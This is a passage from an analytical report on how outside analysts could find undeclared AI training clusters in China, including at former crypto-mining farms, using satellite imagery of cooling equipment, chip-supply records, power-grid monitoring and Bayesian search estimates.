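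The site was open to visitors, and staff remembered days when seven or eight groups came to learn from the company's success. The disguise worked because computers mining cryptocurrency look much like any others from a corridor, and because the people responsible for the power records helped hide the mining.

### Why hidden training could be harder to find

Outsiders can estimate how much mining remains in China only because Bitcoin has a public hash rate and miners connect to shared pools. Even so, they cannot locate most of the sites, and the Cambridge map missed all mining in China for two months. AI training clusters do not contribute to any public total, so if the hidden miners had been training AI models, the Cambridge researchers would have had no data showing their return.

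An AI cluster is also harder for telecom companies to detect than a mine, because it can train on data stored on site without constantly connecting to known addresses. An operator renting out computing would still have customers connecting from outside, but a state body training its own model could keep this traffic very low.

Official support would do the most to keep a computing cluster hidden, because most of the Chinese search methods depend on records held by the state or by companies it controls. If the central government wanted to hide a cluster, it could tell the grid company to keep quiet, and foreign analysts would have no access to the power bills. Fuzhou's party chief falsified power statistics for years while the central government was discouraging mining, and a national project would not have to deceive the central government at all.

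AI computing is also legal, so a cluster would need less disguise than a mine. Its operator could present it as an ordinary commercial data centre and hide only its size, its owner or the model it was training. Gansu's monitoring rules would help provincial officials notice when a data centre's power use didn't match its reported business, but they would not require anyone to tell another country.

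### Why it could be easier

Miners can divide their machines among many small sites, whereas a training cluster usually puts a large load in one place. A 150 MW cluster would use as much power as about 62,000 mining addresses like those found in Jiangsu. A miner can add a megawatt to a factory's load without attracting much notice, but hiding 150 MW would require a very large factory or a cooperative power company.

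Miners can also switch off their machines when inspectors are nearby or when their power use starts to look suspicious. An AI operator could do the same, but it would cost much more.

Chip sales are another possible lead. Canaan's accounts showed growing demand in China even though the company did not publish its customers' locations. AI chips are much scarcer than mining chips and come from fewer suppliers, so a large unexplained purchase should attract more attention. But current counts of AI chips are too rough to find one missing cluster. A 150 MW site would hold about 2% of the computing available to Chinese companies, far less than the margin of error in ChinaTalk's estimate of that total.

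More people would also know about a large site. The Fuzhou company had over 1,000 employees and a foreign partner that eventually took it to court. A secret state project could avoid foreign partners and public advertisements, but it would still need builders, equipment suppliers and engineers.

The Fuzhou mine ran for about three years, and machines were arriving in Xinjiang for most of 2025 before the December shutdown. Detection that slow would come far too late to stop a two-month training run. Building a training cluster would take much longer, perhaps 15 to 20 months at a new site, so investigators would have a better chance of finding it during construction.

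## Looking for an undeclared cluster from outside

Foreign analysts could check China's former crypto-mining farms for AI computing fairly cheaply, because a large cluster's cooling equipment usually shows up in satellite images. The images can't show what the chips are doing, so confirming AI use would take an inspection or a meter on the site's power supply. A cluster could also be in many places other than former mining farms, and watching new construction and chip supply would probably find more.

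### The order of the search

A search should begin with cheap checks and leave those that need China's permission until last:

1. List the former mining farms and the substations or power stations that supplied them.
2. Remove the sites that now have a known user.
3. Compare satellite images from before and after the ban, looking for new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.
4. Look up the remaining sites in company registers, planning approvals, tenders and local news.
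5. Estimate how many chips each site could hold and compare that with the supply in China.
6. Inspect or meter the few sites that still have no explanation.

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellite images, customs data, financial records and tips from whistleblowers without the other country's cooperation. Inspections need that country's consent, and chips that report their own location need agreed rules on hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks how countries use nuclear material, uses satellite images to plan its inspections. China has not agreed to inspections, so for now a search from outside would end with a shortlist of suspicious sites.

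Nobody has published a full list of the old mining farms, so the 26 suspected projects that Sichuan named are the best starting point. Archived images from before June 2021 could fill some gaps by showing large sheds next to dams and substations. Older images are easier to get than new ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

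Buying satellite images of a suspected site costs much less if its address is known. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One image of the whole Zhundong park, which covers 15,500 square kilometres, would cost at least $230,000, but a single farm covers a few square kilometres at most. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, but at ten metres per pixel they don't show individual cooling units.

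Removing known users takes care, because a data centre with an ordinary business may still contain AI chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks data centres on features such as power capacity, rack density and cooling. Few operators disclose AI hardware, so it treats the other sites as unlabelled rather than free of AI. The ranking reflects the strength of the evidence and is not a firm yes or no for each site. In a search of old mines, an analyst could safely remove a mining farm that had become a factory, but should keep a "big data centre" if it has no known customers.

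### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it usually stands outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* cites this equipment as a key reason analysts can find large data centres.

To identify a site, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation close together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, while generators have no fans and usually sit in a row beside the building. In the United States, a substation is normally an open grey yard full of equipment. In China a roof often covers it, so analysts have to look for cables coming out of a plain rectangular building. A warehouse can be as large as a data hall, but FAS notes that it has trucks and loading areas around its edges instead.

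The cooling units also give an estimate of how much power the computers use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is more than 1 because the units also remove heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE is based on power capacity rather than average use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information. It estimates each cooling unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space, using specifications for hundreds of products.

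Suppose an image of a former mine in Sichuan shows 70 new cooling units, each able to remove 2 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the overhead is 1.12. The IT power is 70 × 2 ÷ 1.12, or 125 MW. If the peak PUE is 1.2, the total power is 150 MW. At the ratios of computing to power estimated for Huawei's and VNET's sites in Inner Mongolia, the hall could hold between 60,000 and 70,000 H100-equivalents.

The true range is wider. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the real value 80% of the time. The hall in the example could therefore hold from 43,000 to 98,000 H100-equivalents, a range still narrow enough to distinguish a large training cluster from a small server room.

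In individual checks, the method has often done better than that. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate for comparison, its results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so errors at a new site may be larger.

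The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling units outside. American analysts can often catch such errors by checking a permit that lists the backup generators, but many places do not publish these permits.

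A site's power estimate can also differ from a training cluster's. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them, so a large total may cover several separate clusters.

### How an AI hall differs from a mining shed

Published guides to satellite images describe AI data centres but not Chinese crypto mines, so the comparison below relies on reports from miners and journalists for the mines.

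| Feature | Mining shed | AI hall |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Fans that blow outside air over the machines | Rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building |
| Backup power | Usually none | Usually a row of generators |
| Power supply | Often next to a dam or a high-voltage substation | A substation nearby, often under a roof in China |
| Building | Warehouse, light shed or outdoor shelter | Large enclosed hall, often with a pale, flat roof |

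Wall fans are hard to see from above, so a working mine and an abandoned one may look the same. A change between two images is better evidence than either image alone. If rows of cooling units appear beside a shed that never had any, the new occupant's equipment probably needs much better cooling than mining machines do.

Not seeing such units is weaker evidence, because some of Huawei's systems may not need them and operators usually put water-cooled chillers indoors. FAS adds that the small fans on air-cooled units are generally clear only at a resolution better than 30 centimetres, so they could be invisible in a cheaper image.

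Thermal images may help show which sheds are in use. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. But mining machines, like AI servers, turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a warm roof could belong to either a crypto mine or an AI cluster.

Satellites are most useful when analysts already know where to look. FAS followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. Analysts could use the same method to check how much of Envision's announced 2 GW campus in Ulanqab has been built. In Sichuan they would have to work around cloud cover, especially in the wet season.

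### How much the satellites miss

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, so coverage of China may be much lower. The database also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI says it could miss many sites smaller than 100 MW, and the average mine that Inner Mongolia closed had used 17 MW.

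Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news, existing databases and social media, where an undeclared cluster is less likely to appear, so the 46% figure should not be read as the chance of finding one. FAS doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone without already knowing where they are. The FAS author worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but neither organisation has an obvious reason to understate what the method can do.

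Analysts can recognise much smaller sites in preselected images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that one analysis cannot establish the smallest size analysts could detect.

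A limit near 10 MW makes physical sense because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. An AI hall of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower is unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. At 1 MW, an AI data centre can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel.

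China's less efficient chips make its clusters easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100s draw 10 MW. Matching their computing power with Huawei's chips would take 22 to 25 MW, including cooling, at the efficiency estimated for Inner Mongolia. A cluster of that size would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so finishing within a few months would require a much larger and more visible site.

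These figures are for operators who are not trying to hide, and deliberate concealment would make images, documents and meters all less reliable.

### Following documents and chips

Documents can lead analysts to a place they would not have thought to photograph, as approvals and tenders led Bloomberg to the compound in Yiwu. A rough location is sometimes enough. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county for cleared land and large buildings, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. If a Chinese tender named only a prefecture, analysts could search it in the same way, and a list of old mining substations would give them some places to try first.

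*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records as another source of evidence, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. An order for large cooling units from a remote valley in Aba would be hard to explain by mining. The paper also suggests questioning implausible uses of declared computing, such as a major AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of it on weather simulations.

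Chip supply limits how many clusters there could be. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips in China could fill at most about 30 sites of 150 MW. If analysts suspected 100 such sites, at least about 70 would be false positives.

The records are too incomplete to rule out a single undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. If these were all Huawei 910Cs, they could fill about a dozen 150 MW sites. Most of them probably do ordinary work for companies that publish little about their hardware.

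Customs data cover only part of the supply. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a region that imports far more chips than its declared data centres need. This comparison could reveal a large shipment of Nvidia chips, but not Huawei's chips, which never cross a border on their way to a Chinese data centre. It would also miss smuggled chips, because customs records won't list them under their real description.

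### What electricity use can reveal

A steady load of 10 MW is large enough for a power company to notice, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and crypto mines can have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 crypto-mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Such a load is a reason to look more closely at a building, but it does not show that the building contains AI computing.

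The problem is worse at former crypto mines, because so much mining still goes on in China. If an old mining farm starts drawing 10 MW again, the most likely explanation is that someone has gone back to mining.

#### Flat loads and missing electricity

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how power companies could find even very small clusters. The smallest in the study has 16 H100s and uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. The main sign of a cluster is a flat load. Dividing a customer's average load by its peak gives about 0.5 for a typical business, which uses much less power at night, and nearly 1 for a cluster that runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly ratio above 0.9.

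This test would work poorly at China's former mines, because a crypto mine's load is as flat as an AI cluster's. Parshall studied the American grid, assumed the meters were trustworthy and treated crypto mines as declared. The study also leaves out power that never reaches the grid, so it does not cover a site powered directly by a dam.

Power companies can also look for missing electricity. The power leaving a substation should equal the total on its customers' meters plus small losses in the wires. BC Hydro, British Columbia's power company, used about 9,000 devices to find illegal cannabis farms stealing around 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

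A 150 MW cluster is thousands of times larger than those farms, so a power company that wants to find one should have little trouble. The Fuzhou mine case suggests that the difficulty in China would be getting officials to share honest records.

#### Recognising training with a meter

A faster meter might show that a site is training AI. During training, the chips use less power each time they stop calculating to exchange results. This happens about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer users' questions don't share a rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

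In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a computer could find this rhythm in a whole facility's meter readings. They simulated data centres in which one large job used 90% of the computing power and several small training jobs used the rest. For each test they generated 200 five-minute recordings in which the large job was training and 200 in which it was serving users.

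The rhythm is hard to detect mainly because it changes when a chip slows down or overheats. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. The method detected at least 96% of the training runs while raising a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without a large training job. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

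A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, a data centre without a large training run would set off about three alarms a day. Combining the results over time cut this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without such a run, a rate of 0.15%.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Parshall notes that most commercial smart meters in the United States record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow. The method also assumes that inspectors own the meter and can tell if anyone has tampered with it. Inspectors can therefore use it to confirm a suspicion after gaining access, but not to search from abroad.

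All the results come from simulations. The training model uses published measurements, but nobody has checked the model of chips serving users against a real facility. The chips' own power controls and servers that process large batches of requests can also produce a similar rhythm. Mining machines work independently, so they should not all pause together the way training chips do. A meter could therefore distinguish training from mining even though their total power use looks the same, but the study did not test this.

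### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change an estimate. The example below uses invented numbers. Suppose an analyst has a list of 200 former mining sites and believes that one contains an undeclared cluster. Before the analyst looks at any images, each site has a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of containing it.

The analyst then finds a large new cooling plant at one of the sites. An AI cluster would probably have one, but so would an ordinary data centre, and a few factories and mines might too. The table gives an assumed chance of finding one at each kind of site. The last column is based on the assumption that public records explain half of the cooling plants at other businesses and nine-tenths of those at ordinary data centres, but none at mines or the undeclared cluster.

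| Present use | Assumed number of sites | Chance of a new cooling plant | Expected sites with one | Still unexplained after checking records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or another business | 140 | 2% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Crypto mine | 40 | 5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary data centre | 19 | 80% | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| Undeclared cluster | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 200 | | 20.9 | 5.8 |

About 21 of the 200 sites would have a new cooling plant, and the expected number of undeclared clusters among them is 0.9. The chance that this site is the cluster is therefore 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or 4.3%. The new cooling plant raises that chance almost ninefold, but the site is still far more likely to be an ordinary data centre.

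If the analyst then finds no explanation in the records, the chance rises to 0.9 ÷ 5.8, or about 15%. Checking the records rules out most of the ordinary data centres and leaves only about six sites to inspect. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have to visit 190 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of finding the cluster.

A meter could remove much of the remaining doubt. If it detected training as accurately as Kimpson and colleagues did in five-minute recordings, and nobody at the other sites was training AI, a positive result would raise the chance to about 95%. But a company can lawfully train a model in an ordinary data centre. If companies were doing so in half of the unexplained data centres, the chance after a positive result would be only 53%, and inspectors would still have to find out who was using the chips and whether anyone had declared them.

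These answers depend heavily on the assumed share of sites that hold a cluster. No converted mine has come to light, so one in 200 may be far too high. If the analyst assumed one in 2,000 instead, finding an unexplained cooling plant would raise the chance that a site holds a cluster to just 1.8%.

A cooling plant is also more unusual because there are no known conversions. If none of the 200 sites had become an ordinary data centre, and those 19 sites were empty or housed other businesses, the first image alone would raise the chance of an undeclared cluster from 0.5% to about 15%. Knowing what normally happens to old mines is almost as useful as having a good image of one.

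### Is a mining past a good reason to inspect a site?

A site's history of crypto mining helps inspectors find undeclared clusters only if clusters are more common at former mines than at other sites with enough power. Suppose China has 5,000 suitable sites and 200 of them, or 4%, are former mines. If 4% of undeclared clusters are at former mines, an inspector learns nothing from a site's mining history. If the share is 20%, a former mine is six times as likely as another site to have a cluster, but an inspector who visits only former mines will still miss 80% of the clusters.

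One reason to check the large former mines is that there are few enough for analysts to photograph regularly and compare with images from before the ban. Another is that a search for new construction might miss a converted mine, because the building and the power lines are already there. An analyst who was not watching the site could easily overlook a new row of cooling units.

The available evidence on Chinese AI data centres makes a former crypto mine seem a less likely site. Developers in Ulanqab and Yiwu built on new land, and reusing an old mining shed saves little compared with the price of the chips. The known data centres are mostly commercial, so they are weaker evidence about a state body that wants secrecy. But such a body could choose a military base, a factory or an ordinary data centre, and it is not clear why it would prefer a mine that local officials have already raided.

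New construction is easier to watch, because free images would usually show the work for a year or more before training could start. Analysts would also find many ordinary data centres this way and would need documents to learn who owned them, but they would be looking in the regions where most of China's known AI computing is going.

Other researchers would rather track AI chips than search for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so smaller clusters will matter more. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, as much as about 5,500 American homes. They add that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres at the time went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would mostly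 find no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so the chips are easier to count there.

The argument is strong for chips from Nvidia, whose suppliers are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. It is weaker for China's own chips, because foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories and Huawei's sales records. Tracking new chips also can't locate the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have already brought into China. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but relying more on the chips.

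Random inspections could supplement either approach if there were many small clusters. Parshall considers a training run spread over about 130 clusters of 16 chips, among roughly 235,000 American sites that could hold one. About 2,650 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The US government's main workplace-safety agency carries out more than ten times as many inspections each year. Random visits are a poor way to find a single large cluster, because images and documents narrow that search much faster.

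How thorough the search needs to be depends on what a government could gain by breaking an agreement. In the standard model that Parshall uses, a government will cheat only if its chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it if the penalty equals the gain, but inspectors need a 90% chance if the gain is nine times the penalty. A search limited to old mines could not reach even 50% unless at least half of all undeclared clusters were there, and nothing found so far suggests that they are.

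An analyst with a small budget should therefore spend most of it on tracking new construction and chips. Checking the largest former mines once or twice a year, especially those with grid connections above 10 MW, would add little to the cost. A new cooling plant that no public record explained would be a good reason to ask for an inspection, though a history of mining alone would not justify one.
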